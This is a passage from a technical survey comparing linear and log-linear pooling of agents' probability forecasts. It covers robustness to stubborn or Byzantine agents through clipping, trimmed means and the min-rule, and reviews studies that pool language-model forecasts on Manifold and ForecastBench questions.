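| 40% likely if true, 60% if false | negative | 1.33 | −0.24 |

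The conservative agent is underconfident and the radical one is overconfident. Liu and colleagues prove that a connected network of conservative agents learns the truth. They state that a network of only radical agents always remains uncertain, even though each agent would have learned the truth alone. They add, citing earlier work, that the same agents would learn under log-linear pooling. Under the log-linear formula, overconfidence raises their learning rate to 1.32 per round, compared with 0.83 for agents that read the evidence correctly.

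The claim about radical agents seems too broad. The proof shows that once the group is nearly certain, its belief in the truth falls on average. But this is also true of an isolated radical agent, which still learns the truth because the average is dominated by large but rare setbacks. In the slightly different arrangement with a central server, the linear rate formula gives a learning rate of 0.83 for two agents of the 90% type. With ten, a small belief in the falsehood would grow at 0.33 per round. The claim is safer for large groups, and Liu and colleagues found that the group stayed uncertain in simulations with 100 radical agents.

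Another simulation had 90 conservative agents and 10 negative ones. The network learned the truth when every agent gave itself 10% or 50% of the weight in its own average, but stayed uncertain when self-weight was high enough. The conservative agents' underconfidence slows linear pooling, but it also helps the group tolerate some errors by other agents. Here it lowers the group's average ratio to 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 1.33 = 0.88. The average would have been 1.03 if the 90 had read their evidence correctly.

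For networks that mix pooling rules, Oukaci and colleagues leave open whether their convergence result would still hold if an agent's model of the truth were only the closest available match to the data, not an exact one.

### An agent that never listens

Following earlier work, Ntemos and colleagues distinguish "weak" malicious agents, which only falsify their likelihoods, from "strong" ones, which can also filter out what honest agents tell them. A stubborn agent, which ignores everyone and never changes its report, is an extreme version of the second kind. *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents* (2019) represents bots that spread fake news as stubborn agents, in a model similar to that of Jadbabaie and colleagues. It finds that the damage depends on where the bots are in the network, and that the most damaging positions are not the intuitive ones.

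The threshold theorem doesn't apply to a stubborn agent, because no other agent influences it, even indirectly. If the honest agents received no new evidence, either pooling rule would eventually lead them all to adopt the stubborn agent's report.

Suppose the stubborn agent always reports 1% for the truth, which is a log odds of −4.6. Nine honest agents each gain D of evidence per round, again using the average in place of random observations, and they give all ten agents equal weight. Under log-linear pooling, if the honest agents' log odds are λ at the start of a round, they become

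0.9(λ + D) + 0.1 × (−4.6)

at the end. They stop changing when this equals λ, which gives

λ = 0.9D/0.1 − 4.6 = 9D − 4.6

The honest agents settle at just under 48% belief in the truth when D = 0.5, so they slightly favour the falsehood, but at 99% when D = 1. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the final value, so more than half of the original gap is closed after seven rounds.

Under linear pooling, the honest belief p settles where

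p = 0.9 × pe^D/(pe^D + 1 − p) + 0.1 × 0.01

The fraction is an honest agent's belief after updating. The solution is about 75% with D = 0.5 and 84% with D = 1.

Doubling the evidence thus moves the log-linear group from 48% to 99%, but the linear group only from 75% to 84%. The next table shows how the outcome depends on the stubborn agent's report:

| Stubborn report | Log-linear, D = 0.5 | Linear, D = 0.5 | Log-linear, D = 1 | Linear, D = 1 |
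|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 99.99% | 92.3% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 74.9% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 74.6% | 44.8% | 84.2% |
| one in a million | 0.009% | 74.6% | 0.8% | 84.2% |
| zero | 0% | 74.6% | 0% | 84.2% |

As the report approaches zero, the linear group's belief hardly changes, while the log-linear group's belief falls toward zero. A report of exactly zero fixes the log-linear group's belief at zero permanently. The two pooling rules do equally well when the report is about 3.3% for D = 0.5, or about 0.07% for D = 1. Log-linear pooling does better than linear pooling above those values and worse below them.

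The pattern is the same as for a single pooled forecast, but repetition makes moderate errors more damaging. In the earlier one-off example, nine agents at 99% and one at 1% gave a log-linear pool of 97.5%. A stubborn agent that repeats its 1% every round can hold the honest agents below 50%, because it pulls harder as they grow more confident. If their evidence is weak, they never get near 99%.

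Adding honest agents reduces a stubborn agent's influence much more under log-linear pooling than under linear pooling. With 99 honest agents and D = 0.5, the log-linear group's log odds settle at 99 × 0.5 − 4.6 = 44.9, which is practically certain. The linear group settles at 97.5%. Log-linear pooling would do worse only if the stubborn agent reported a probability below about 10⁻²⁰.

Random observations again hurt linear pooling more. If the nine honest agents' observations are 80% reliable and the stubborn agent reports 1%, the log-linear group's average log odds correspond to 95%, and its belief is usually between 89% and 97%. Linear pooling would give 82% with average evidence, but about 73% with random observations.

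### When agents also share how they read evidence

In all these models, an agent that misreads evidence passes on its conclusions but not its way of reading the evidence. Agents that explain their reasoning to one another may pass on both. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) models this by giving each agent a belief and an interpretation, which is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to each possible observation under each answer.

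In every round, each agent replaces its interpretation with a log-linear pool of its neighbours' interpretations, forms a log-linear pool of their beliefs, and then updates on its own observation using the new interpretation. Interpretations and beliefs can travel through different networks, so an agent that few others believe may still greatly influence how they read evidence.

Data never changes the interpretations, so their long-run behaviour is easy to work out. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that the interpretations converge to a log-linear pool of everyone's original interpretations, weighted by centrality in the interpretation network. If a single answer best fits the agents' combined observations under that shared interpretation, the group becomes certain of it. Each agent's observations count in that combination in proportion to the agent's centrality in the belief network.

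Their running example concerns a vaccine that 70% of people have received. Two communities, each represented by one agent, both see 40% of severe cases occur among the vaccinated, which means that the vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease. They judge this figure by different standards:

| | Share of severe cases expected among the vaccinated if the vaccine works | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
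| Community 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Community 2 | 5% | 80% |

Community 1 reads the data correctly and gains 0.17 of evidence per round that the vaccine works. Community 2 expects near-perfect protection, so the same data give it 0.17 of evidence per round that the vaccine doesn't work.

If Community 2 has only 10% of the influence over beliefs and the communities share beliefs alone, both learn the truth at a rate of 0.14. But if they also share interpretations, and Community 2 has 90% of the influence over those, both adopt a standard close to its own and become certain that the vaccine doesn't work, at a rate of 0.12. Community 1 still has most of the influence over beliefs, but it now misreads its own data. If the two communities swap roles in both networks, sharing beliefs alone leads both to the wrong conclusion, while also sharing interpretations leads them to the truth.

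Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that both outcomes are possible for some pair of networks whenever all agents see the same kind of data and the group contains at least one accurate agent and one that misreads the data. When all agents see the same kind of data, the answer the group reaches depends on influence over interpretations and not on influence over beliefs.

One agent that misreads evidence doesn't necessarily mislead the group. If nine agents share Community 1's standard, one has Community 2's, and all have equal influence in both networks, the group learns the truth at a rate of 0.16 with shared interpretations and 0.14 without them. By direct calculation, Community 2's standard would reverse the group's conclusion only if it had about 64% of the influence over interpretations, or about 84% if the agents averaged their interpretations arithmetically. Averaging them arithmetically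 is harder to corrupt in this example because Community 2's extreme 5% has less effect on an arithmetic mean.

Sharing interpretations can also cause harm when every agent starts with an accurate one. Suppose a vaccine works in two communities, but half of severe cases in Community 1 are among the vaccinated, compared with 5% in Community 2. Each community's interpretation of an effective vaccine matches its own data exactly. If the communities share only beliefs, they learn the truth. If they also share interpretations, and Community 1 has 90% of the influence over beliefs while Community 2 has 90% of the influence over interpretations, they agree that the vaccine doesn't work. Community 2's interpretation is accurate for its own data but misleads Community 1 when Community 1 applies it. In general, if every agent starts with an accurate interpretation of the truth for its own data, sharing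 interpretations can prevent the group from learning the truth but can never make learning possible where sharing beliefs alone would fail.

It is impossible to tell from the group's confidence which of these things has happened, since doubt disappears exponentially whether the shared interpretation is good or bad. Real agents might revise an interpretation that kept predicting the wrong observations, and Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides note that this might correct some misreadings.

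## Rules that limit how much one agent can move the pool

Log-linear pooling learns quickly and copes well with moderate errors, but one extreme enough report can outweigh any number of honest agents. The rules in this section limit the effect of such a report. Unlike learned weights, they need no record of past forecasts, so a system can use them from the first question. However, they can also limit a correct report, because an extreme probability may reflect either a mistake or a discovery, and the two can't be distinguished from the probability alone.

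### Clipping

A system that clips at 1% treats any report below 1% as 1% and any report above 99% as 99%. Each report's log odds then stay between −4.6 and 4.6, so in a group of ten, one report contributes at most 0.46 to the pooled log odds in either direction.

In the earlier example, nine agents said 99%, the tenth said 10⁻²⁰, and the log-linear pool fell to 38%. With clipping, the tenth report counts as 1% and the pool is 97.5%, well above the linear pool's 89.1%. Clipping helps less when the other agents are unsure. If the nine say 60%, the clipped pool is 47.6%, which still favours the wrong answer. A limit of 5% would raise it to 51.8% but lower the pool in the first example to 91.3%.

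Clipping also reduces the influence of honest agents with strong evidence. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) points out that when agents have independent evidence, a Bayesian adds up their log odds, after correcting for the prior they share. An agent whose evidence justifies a report of one in a million has log odds of −13.8, and clipping at 1% removes two thirds of that. The pool also can't exceed 99%, even if all ten agents have good reason to say 99.99%. A fixed 1% floor is unsuitable when there are many possible answers, such as the sequences of 20 fair coin flips, each of which should get a probability of about one in a million.

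When agents exchange beliefs repeatedly, a fixed limit on the beliefs they receive keeps them from approaching certainty. Suppose ten honest agents each gain 0.5 of evidence per round, give one another equal weight, and clip the beliefs they receive at 1% and 99%. Their belief in the truth settles at about 99% instead of approaching 100%. Clipping also means that a stubborn agent has no more influence when it reports less than 1% than when it reports 1%. If one of the ten always reports one in a million, the other nine settle at a 47.6% belief in the truth, compared with 0.009% without clipping. If the nine each gain 1 of evidence per round instead, they settle at 97.5%, compared with 0.8% without clipping.

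### Medians and trimmed means

A trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. The median keeps only the middle report, or averages the middle two if the number of reports is even. On a yes/no question with an odd number of agents, using the median makes the choice between geometric and arithmetic averaging irrelevant. Log odds rise whenever probability does, so the median of the log odds and the median of the probabilities are the same forecast.

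If at most k agents are bad, the trimmed mean always lies within the range of the honest reports. A bad report survives the trimming only if k other reports are at least as high and k are at least as low. At most k − 1 of the other agents are bad, so at least one report on each side is honest. The median gives the same protection if fewer than half the agents are bad. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) contrasts this with clipping reports to within a fixed distance of an anchor. Such clipping keeps the average near the anchor even if every agent is hostile, but the average may lie outside the honest range.

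The table compares the rules in groups of ten, with one report dropped from each end for the trimmed mean. The figures are pooled probabilities of "yes", which is the true answer in the first two rows and the false one in the third:

| Reports | Linear | Log-linear | Log-linear, clipped at 1% | Median or trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 99%, a bad agent says 10⁻²⁰ | 89.1% | 38% | 97.5% | 99% |
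| Nine say 60%, a bad agent says 10⁻²⁰ | 54.0% | 1.4% | 47.6% | 60% |
| Nine say 50%, an expert rightly says one in a million | 45.0% | 20.1% | 38.7% | 50% |

The median and trimmed mean do best in the first two rows and worst in the third, where they ignore the only informed agent. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) warns about this in groups of language models that each see different evidence, since an honest specialist may be an outlier "precisely because it saw information that other specialists did not". In the earlier virus example, both rules would ignore the one person who had checked the database.

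The loss is smaller when honest agents have similar information. If ten honest agents' log odds have independent, normally distributed errors, the median's variance is about 38% higher than the mean's. Dropping only the highest and lowest reports and averaging the rest gives a variance about 5% higher than the mean's.

The median can also be unstable when honest agents disagree. If four agents report 90% and four report 10%, a ninth can set the median at either value without reporting anything extreme. Dropping the highest and lowest reports and averaging the remaining log odds limits the ninth agent to moving the pool between 42% and 58%.

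Several recent systems apply such rules to language models. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) asks many model agents for the same probabilities, drops the top and bottom 10% of the estimates, averages the rest and rescales the averages to sum to one. This is meant to reduce the effect of hallucinations and other extreme values. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tests the median alongside the arithmetic and log-odds means on model forecasts.

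Other systems pool scores instead of beliefs. *RoPoLL* (2026) replaces the arithmetic mean in a panel of model judges with the geometric median, the point whose total distance from all the reports is smallest. Despite its name, this has nothing to do with geometric averaging, and for single numbers it is the ordinary median. It tolerates bad judges up to just under half the panel, and the system doesn't need to know how many there are. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) uses the same rule for agents that score one another's answers. (In distributed computing, a Byzantine agent is one that may do anything, including telling different neighbours different things.)

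### When is a trimmed mean the best possible rule?

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) proves that a trimmed mean is optimal in one setting. Each truthful expert receives a signal that points to "yes" or "no" and reports it. These experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in ways unknown to the system. Up to k adversaries know the true answer and everyone's reports, and can coordinate. The system receives only the number of "yes" reports and turns it into a probability.

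Guo and Kong judge a rule by its worst-case regret. Regret is the rule's expected loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who knows how the signals are correlated and which experts are truthful. If the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, the best rule counts each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, drops the k highest and k lowest reports, and averages the rest.

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and a group of ten contains nine truthful experts who are 80% reliable and one adversary. Dropping one report from each end gives a worst-case regret of 0.225. By direct calculation, the regret would be 0.28 with none dropped and about 0.26 with two dropped from each end, so misjudging the number of adversaries loses some of the benefit. (Guo and Kong's printed formula for this case appears to have a sign error, since it gives a lower regret for dropping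 none than for the optimum.) The theorem applies here as long as adversaries make up no more than 37.5% of the group. When there are too many adversaries, the best rule is to ignore the reports.

The absolute gap is an unusual way to score probabilities, because a forecaster minimises it by reporting 0 or 1 rather than an honest belief. Under squared loss (the Brier score), the best rule is more cautious, and in the same example its forecasts stay between 22.5% and 77.5%. This rule also depends on the prior and on how accurate the experts are, so using it requires knowing both.

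Guo and Kong tested the squared-loss rule with 100 image classifiers, each trained on 20,000 of the 50,000 training images in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The classifiers judged whether an image belonged to a given class, such as cats. When the added adversaries always contradicted the majority of the truthful classifiers, the rule had lower regret than simple averaging or majority vote, though majority vote came close. When a small number of adversaries answered at random, simple averaging did better, because the rule is designed to protect against attacks that did not occur in this test.

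These experts can say only "yes" or "no", so nobody can report 10⁻²⁰. Guo and Kong also show that pooling does much worse when experts report probabilities. Suppose one expert knows the answer and reports 100% for it, the other truthful experts know nothing and report 50%, and one adversary reports 100% for the opposite answer. The set of reports is the same whichever answer is true, so no pooling rule can do better in the worst case than always giving 50%, however many truthful experts there are. With m possible answers, m − 1 adversaries are enough to have the same effect.

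This result covers cases where one truthful expert knows everything and nobody else can confirm it. More generally, Guo and Kong bound the worst-case regret by how far changing k experts' reports could move the ideal forecast. A group can therefore resist a bad agent only if several honest agents have enough information to replace any one of them.

### Trimming in every round

When agents exchange beliefs repeatedly, the same idea can protect log-linear pooling from an agent that keeps sending false reports. *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Su and Vaidya, 2016) gives two algorithms for networks in which up to f agents are Byzantine. The honest agents know f but not which agents are Byzantine.

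Their first algorithm treats each agent's log beliefs as a point with one coordinate per answer. For every subset of (m + 1)f + 1 reports, where m is the number of answers and f is the number of possible bad agents, an agent splits the reports into f + 1 groups and finds a point that is a weighted average of the reports in each group. At least one group contains no bad agent, so the point is a weighted average of honest log beliefs. The agent then averages these points with its own log beliefs and adds its evidence. This is extremely slow, since with five answers, two possible bad agents and 20 reports, each agent would have to process 77,520 subsets per round.

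Su and Vaidya therefore proposed a cheaper algorithm that compares two answers at a time. For each pair, an agent in each round:

1. collects its neighbours' log-belief ratios
2. drops the f highest and the f lowest
3. averages the rest with its own ratio
4. adds the log-likelihood ratio of all its own observations so far.

Apart from the last step, this is log-linear pooling with a trimmed mean. The protection can slow learning only slightly. Suppose nine honest agents have 80% reliable observations, everyone hears everyone else, and a tenth agent always sends the lowest report. If the honest agents drop one report from each end and add only their new observation each round, they learn at about 0.76 per round, however extreme the tenth agent's reports are. Nine honest agents on their own would learn at 0.83. The difference arises because each agent drops its highest honest neighbour's report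 along with the bad one.

The network needs spare connections for this to work. However one removes the bad agents and then up to f more incoming links from each honest agent, the remaining network must contain exactly one connected group that receives nothing from agents outside it, and that group's observations must be able to distinguish the truth from every false answer. Su and Vaidya show that every consensus-based algorithm needs this condition. Their first algorithm needs a stricter version, in which up to mf links per agent may be removed.

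Adding all past observations again in every round makes the agents overconfident. With no bad agents, the log-belief ratio grows with the square of the number of rounds, although the evidence grows only linearly. In a group of ten equally informed agents, each agent is on average more confident after 20 rounds than someone who had seen all ten agents' observations. The group still finds the truth in the long run, but its probabilities aren't calibrated.

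*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies a related trimming method to groups of language models. It also criticises an earlier design that selected answers by the models' self-reported confidence, because that design assumes a malicious model will report its confidence honestly. In the newer method, the model that receives an answer judges how much confidence the answer deserves. The same criticism applies to ordinary log-linear pooling, because an agent can gain influence over the pool by exaggerating its confidence.

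### The min-rule

Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, replaced averaging with taking a minimum. Each agent keeps a private belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule using only its own observations, and a public belief, which it shares. In every round, the agent sets its public belief in each answer to the lowest of its new private belief, its own last public belief and its neighbours' last public beliefs. It then rescales the results to sum to one.

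Under this rule, every agent eventually rejects a false answer at least as fast as the best-informed agent would alone. If that agent's observations have a KL divergence of D, its private belief in the false answer shrinks roughly as e^(−Dt), and its public belief must shrink at least as fast, apart from a constant factor. A neighbour adopts that low belief one round later, the neighbour's neighbours a round after that, and so on. The delay depends on the size of the network but is fixed, so it doesn't change the long-run rate. Rescaling doesn't change the rate either, because belief in the truth stays above some positive level.

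Log-linear pooling instead learns at the average rate, weighted by centrality. In one simulation by Mitra and colleagues, only one of five agents was informative, with D = 0.087, and all five had equal centrality. The log-linear rate was approaching a fifth of D, or 0.017, while the min-rule achieved the full rate. Adding five more uninformative agents halved the log-linear rate but left the min-rule's unchanged.

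The min-rule therefore completely solves the problem of an uninformative agent. It gains less when every agent is well informed. With ten agents whose observations are 80% reliable, its guaranteed rate is 0.83, the same as the log-linear rate. It can also spread the effect of misleading observations, since the lowest belief in the truth may come from an agent that has had a run of them. Mitra and colleagues prove that such a run can't keep lowering belief in the truth forever.

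A liar is a much bigger problem. If one agent gives the truth a probability of zero, its neighbours adopt zero, pass it on and never recover. The rule has no weights that could limit the liar's influence. Even a moderate report does a lot of damage. If we apply the rule once to nine agents who give "yes" 99% and one who gives it 1%, the lowest belief in "yes" and the lowest belief in "no" are both 1%, so the result is 50%. If the tenth agent instead gives "yes" a probability of one in a million, the result is 0.01%, compared with 94% under log-linear pooling.

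Mitra and colleagues limit a bad agent's influence by trimming extreme beliefs. Their Byzantine version assumes each honest agent has at most f bad neighbours. For each answer, an agent with at least 2f + 1 neighbours drops its neighbours' f highest and f lowest beliefs, then takes the lowest of the remaining beliefs and its own private belief. An agent with fewer neighbours uses only its private belief. Any neighbour's belief that survives the trimming is at least as high as some honest neighbour's, so a bad agent cannot push belief in the truth below all the honest agents' beliefs.

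Honest agents need enough connections to pass on their low beliefs in a false answer. Every group of agents that can't distinguish that answer from the truth by their own observations must have at least one member with 2f + 1 or more neighbours outside the group. So at least 2f + 1 agents must be able to distinguish the two answers, unless every agent can. If each neighbourhood may contain up to one bad agent (f = 1), this minimum is three. A computer can easily check this condition, unlike the one for Su and Vaidya's algorithms.

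The protection can also make learning much slower. An agent that drops the lowest beliefs may drop those of the best-informed agent, so the guaranteed rate falls to that of the least informed honest agent that can distinguish the two answers. In a network where some of these agents have a D of 0.83 and others have 0.02, the guarantee falls from 0.83 to 0.02, which may be lower than the log-linear rate without any bad agents.

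Mitra and colleagues tested this version on nine agents and three possible answers. From round 20 on, one agent always assigned 10% to the true answer and 45% to each false one. Neither linear nor log-linear pooling recovered from the attack, but the trimmed min-rule still led to the truth. This fits the earlier calculations, in which a stubborn agent can hold back either pool even with moderate reports.

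### How many bad agents a network can tolerate

Averaging log odds is ordinary averaging of numbers, so results about averaging over networks apply to it directly. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) studied agents that start with fixed numbers and try to agree on the honest agents' average through gossip, meaning they exchange values with their neighbours. The agents receive no new observations, so the results cover the pooling step but not the speed of learning.

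Each agent calculates the difference between its number and each neighbour's, combines these differences with a rule that limits large ones, and adjusts its number accordingly. Gaucher and colleagues call the process robust if it brings the honest agents' numbers closer, on average, to their original mean.

Whether an algorithm can be robust depends on b, the largest total weight of any honest agent's bad neighbours, and on μ, the algebraic connectivity of the honest agents' network. Algebraic connectivity is zero if the network consists of separate parts, and larger if it is harder to split. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no algorithm can be robust on every network with given values of b and μ unless 2b < μ, though particular networks may tolerate more. If everyone is connected with equal weights, the condition requires bad agents to make up less than a third of the group. A central server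 that takes a median can tolerate almost half, but in a network without a server, a bad agent can tell different neighbours different things.

Gaucher and colleagues also give a practical rule that clips large differences and is robust if 4b < μ. In a fully connected group, this condition holds when fewer than a fifth of the agents are bad. The rule is therefore guaranteed to tolerate one bad agent in a group of ten, although the theoretical limit is three.

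Even then, the honest agents may agree on the wrong number. Each round brings them closer together but also lets the bad agent shift their average, and these shifts accumulate. For ten fully connected agents, one of them bad, the bound allows a shift of up to two thirds of a standard deviation of the honest agents' starting log odds after one round, and up to two standard deviations in the long run. If the honest agents start in complete agreement, the bad agent can't move them.

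Gaucher and colleagues note that this protection requires a clipping threshold that adapts to the reports. With a fixed limit on log odds, such as clipping at 1%, a bad agent can still pull a group that agrees on 99% down to 97.5%. Their rule sets the threshold by the size of the differences between neighbours, so the closer the honest agents are to one another, the less a bad agent can move them.

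## Evidence from pooled forecasts of language models

Researchers have compared pooling rules by applying them to the same language model forecasts on real questions and checking the results against the outcomes. Each system pools once, and the researchers don't deliberately make any forecaster worse, so these studies test ordinary miscalibration, often in most of the group at once. The linear pool has done better when the models were confident but had little relevant information. When they had more, the two pools have performed about equally well, or the log-linear pool has been slightly ahead.

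### Why averaging log odds worked well with people

The practical case for averaging log odds came from results on human forecasts, reported by Satopää and colleagues in 2014 and Jaime Sevilla in 2021. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two reasons that Baron and colleagues gave in 2014 for making pooled human forecasts more extreme. People compress their probabilities towards 50%, and each person has partly independent information. Both leave the average too close to 50%, which the log-linear pool partly corrects when the forecasters are on the same side of it.

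Neither reason necessarily holds for language models. Models trained on much of the same text may have little independent information, and some produce high-confidence forecasts with little evidence.

### Fifteen models without search

Igor Douven tested pooled forecasts from 15 language models in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, published in July 2026. Ten were cloud models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and the other five were small enough to run locally. Each model estimated the probabilities of 254 statements based on questions from Manifold Markets, where people bet play money on future events. Douven prompted the models to think briefly and not to search the internet.

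A model may remember the outcome of an event that happened before its training ended. Douven therefore compared the pooling rules mainly on the 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than any of the models' training cutoffs. On these, the linear pool of all 15 models had a Brier score of 0.313. The median scored 0.343, and the log-linear pool was worse still. The order was the same within each type of model:

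| Group | Linear pool | Median | Log-linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cloud models | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.360 |
| Five local models | 0.340 | 0.354 | 0.378 |

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten all of them. As a group, the models gave confident forecasts that barely distinguished true statements from false ones. The linear pool of all 15 gave a randomly chosen true statement a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one about 49.8% of the time, which is no better than chance.

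We can see why this favours the linear pool by splitting the Brier score into three parts. For a forecast p and an outcome y of 1 or 0,

(p − y)² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)² − 2(p − 0.5)(y − 0.5)

The second term is the penalty for moving away from 50%. The third reduces the score if the forecast leans the right way and increases it otherwise. A forecaster who always says 90% or 10%, for example, has to lean the right way more than 70% of the time to beat someone who always says 50%.

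If the forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes and about half the statements are true, the third term averages roughly zero, so the score is about 0.25 plus the average squared distance of the forecasts from 50%. A score of 0.313 then means that the pooled forecasts were typically about 25 percentage points from 50%. The cloud models' log-linear score of 0.360 would mean about 33 points.

Averaging brings a forecast back towards 50% when models make confident errors in opposite directions, but not when they share the error. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 98%, 95% and 60% to a false statement. The linear pool is 84% and the log-linear pool is 92%, giving Brier scores of 0.71 and 0.84. If the statement is true, the scores are 0.02 and 0.01. The log-linear pool therefore does better on average only if statements with these three forecasts are true more than 88% of the time. That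 may well be the case for cautious people with different sources, but it was far from true of these models.

Douven suggests that the linear pool beat the median because it captured more signal. This seems unlikely, since the linear pool ranked the statements no better than chance. It probably did better because its forecasts stayed closer to 50%.

The linear pool also did better when some models might have known the answers. On the original set of 208 questions, most of which resolved before September 2025, the cloud models scored 0.254 with the linear pool and 0.287 with the log-linear pool.

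Douven also trained a logistic regression on the 160 earlier questions. It converts a weighted sum of the models' probabilities into a single probability. On the 94 later questions it scored 0.241, the best result of any method in the main comparison. Nine of its 15 weights were negative, so when one of those nine models raised its probability, the combined forecast fell. Neither pool can do this, because their weights can't be negative. Models whose errors differed from everyone else's tended to get the largest weights, and a model's weight was almost unrelated to its accuracy. A model that is often wrong can therefore still be useful if its errors are predictable.

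However, the improvement over always forecasting 50% is only 0.009, on 94 questions. A much simpler formula did almost as well, scoring 0.243. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function to the difference. Since the difference lies between −1 and 1, the formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, so some of its advantage over the pools probably comes from avoiding extreme forecasts. Douven also derived the formula partly from some of the same 94 questions.

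### Learned weights on ForecastBench

Peng and colleagues had much more data, taken from ForecastBench, which regularly asks models about future events and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The forecasts date from July 2024 to June 2026 and come from 70 forecasters, each a specific combination of model, prompt and information. They arranged the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, and the members of each group had all answered the same 1,000 or more yes/no questions.

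In each group, they asked whether two weaker forecasters together could match the best single one. This gave 1,121 pairs. They learned each pair's weights on about half the questions and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often each rule succeeded:

| Rule | Brier score at least as good as the best forecaster's | Brier score within 5% of the best forecaster's | Calibration error at least as low as the best forecaster's |
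|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 28.1% | 65.1% | 68.9% |
| Learned log-odds | 7.5% | 41.7% | 26.0% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 30.8% | 24.2% |
| Log-linear pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 33.5% | 27.9% |

With equal weights, neither pool is clearly better. The linear pool matches the best forecaster slightly more often, while the log-linear pool comes within 5% slightly more often and is slightly better calibrated.

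The learned linear rule performs far better than the others, but it differs from a standard linear pool. Its weights must be non-negative but needn't add up to one, and it caps results at 100%. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, with weights of 0.45 and 0.23. If both models say 90%, the rule gives 61%, and if both say 10%, it gives 7%. The rule therefore corrects a tilt towards "yes" as well as averaging the forecasts.

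The weights in the learned log-odds rule don't have to add up to one either, but this only lets the rule move forecasts towards or away from 50%. Two reports of 50% always give 50%. To correct a bias towards one outcome, the rule would need a constant term, which Peng and colleagues didn't include.

This mattered most on finance questions, which were also analysed separately. In one finance group, the best learned linear "pair" had weights of 0.54 and zero, so it was a single model with its probabilities cut almost in half. It scored 0.201, compared with 0.247 for the best individual forecaster. The best log-odds pair scored 0.246. Its weights of 0.18 and 0.11 turn two reports of 90% into 65%, so it mostly moved forecasts towards 50%.

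The way ForecastBench builds some of its questions may explain the tilt. Half of the original question set paired two events and asked for the probability of every combination: both happen, only the first, only the second, or neither (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). Exactly one of the four comes true, so three quarters of these forecasts are about outcomes that don't happen. A model that assigns too high a probability to these combinations will benefit from a rule that scales all its probabilities down.

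The weights suggest that the tilt is mostly in the older forecasts. In nine of the 16 main groups, the best linear pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.80. In the other seven, they add up to between 0.99 and 1.06, almost as in an ordinary linear pool. Those are the seven groups that include Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, so their shared forecasts are all fairly recent. Newer models may be less tilted, or the mix of questions may have changed. The learned linear rule found a pair that matched the best forecaster in three of these seven groups and in eight of the nine older ones. The log-odds rule did so in two of the seven and six of the nine.

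Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone could explain their results by correcting each weaker forecaster separately, using a slope and a constant term in log odds. The best corrected forecaster matched the group's best original forecaster in seven of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only two. Combining two forecasters therefore seems to add something beyond correcting one. This doesn't settle whether linear or log-odds averaging combines them better, because the log-odds rule still lacked a constant term. The gap between the two rules also narrowed in larger pools. With three forecasters, the linear rule succeeded in 12 groups and the log-odds rule in 11. With four or five, each succeeded in 11.

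For two forecasters, the sum of the learned log-odds weights is the extremizing factor γ in the formula that Tammet and colleagues give. On politics questions, ten of 12 groups had a best pair with γ above 1, though never above about 1.2, so those pairs needed mild extremizing, as human crowds usually do. On finance questions, seven of nine groups had a best pair with γ below 1, and as low as 0.29, so most of those pairs needed their combined forecast moved toward 50% instead.

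The models' forecasts were also much less accurate on finance. The best forecaster in each group had a Brier score between 0.075 and 0.111 on politics and between 0.210 and 0.247 on finance, where a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The learned linear rule matched the best forecaster for 22% of pairs on politics and 82% on finance, while the log-odds rule did so for 17% and 11%. As in Douven's study, linear averaging had its largest advantage where the forecasters had little information, although here some of that advantage comes from correcting the tilt.

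These percentages need some caution because the same forecaster appears in many pairs and often in several groups, so the 1,121 pairs are far from independent. Peng and colleagues also used the test questions themselves to identify the best forecaster and the best pairs. They were asking whether a good pair existed, and finding one afterwards is easier than picking one in advance.

Their results also provide no evidence about the veto. If any forecaster reports exactly zero and none reports 100%, they set the pooled forecast to zero under every rule, including the linear one. This removes the linear pool's main protection against a confident mistake.

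### Forecasters with better information

Douven's models had to answer from memory, but the best forecasting systems no longer do. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) compared a new search-based agent with three systems that led the ForecastBench leaderboard in April 2026, all of which also used search and other tools. The agent saw prediction-market prices and was significantly more accurate overall than a simple baseline made from those prices and historical base rates. Results from groups of models that know almost nothing about a question are therefore a poor guide to groups of the best current forecasters.

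When forecasts are informative and fairly similar, the pooling rule makes little difference. Karger and colleagues (2024) combined forecasts from several models and prompts, but didn't list a score for an ordinary linear pool. The log-linear pool scored 0.194 and the median 0.197, a difference well within the margin of error. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a search-based system that makes ten forecasts per question. The linear pool of these forecasts scored 0.1140, the trimmed mean 0.1142 and the median 0.1138. All three did much better than a single forecast, but the comparison didn't include the log-linear pool.

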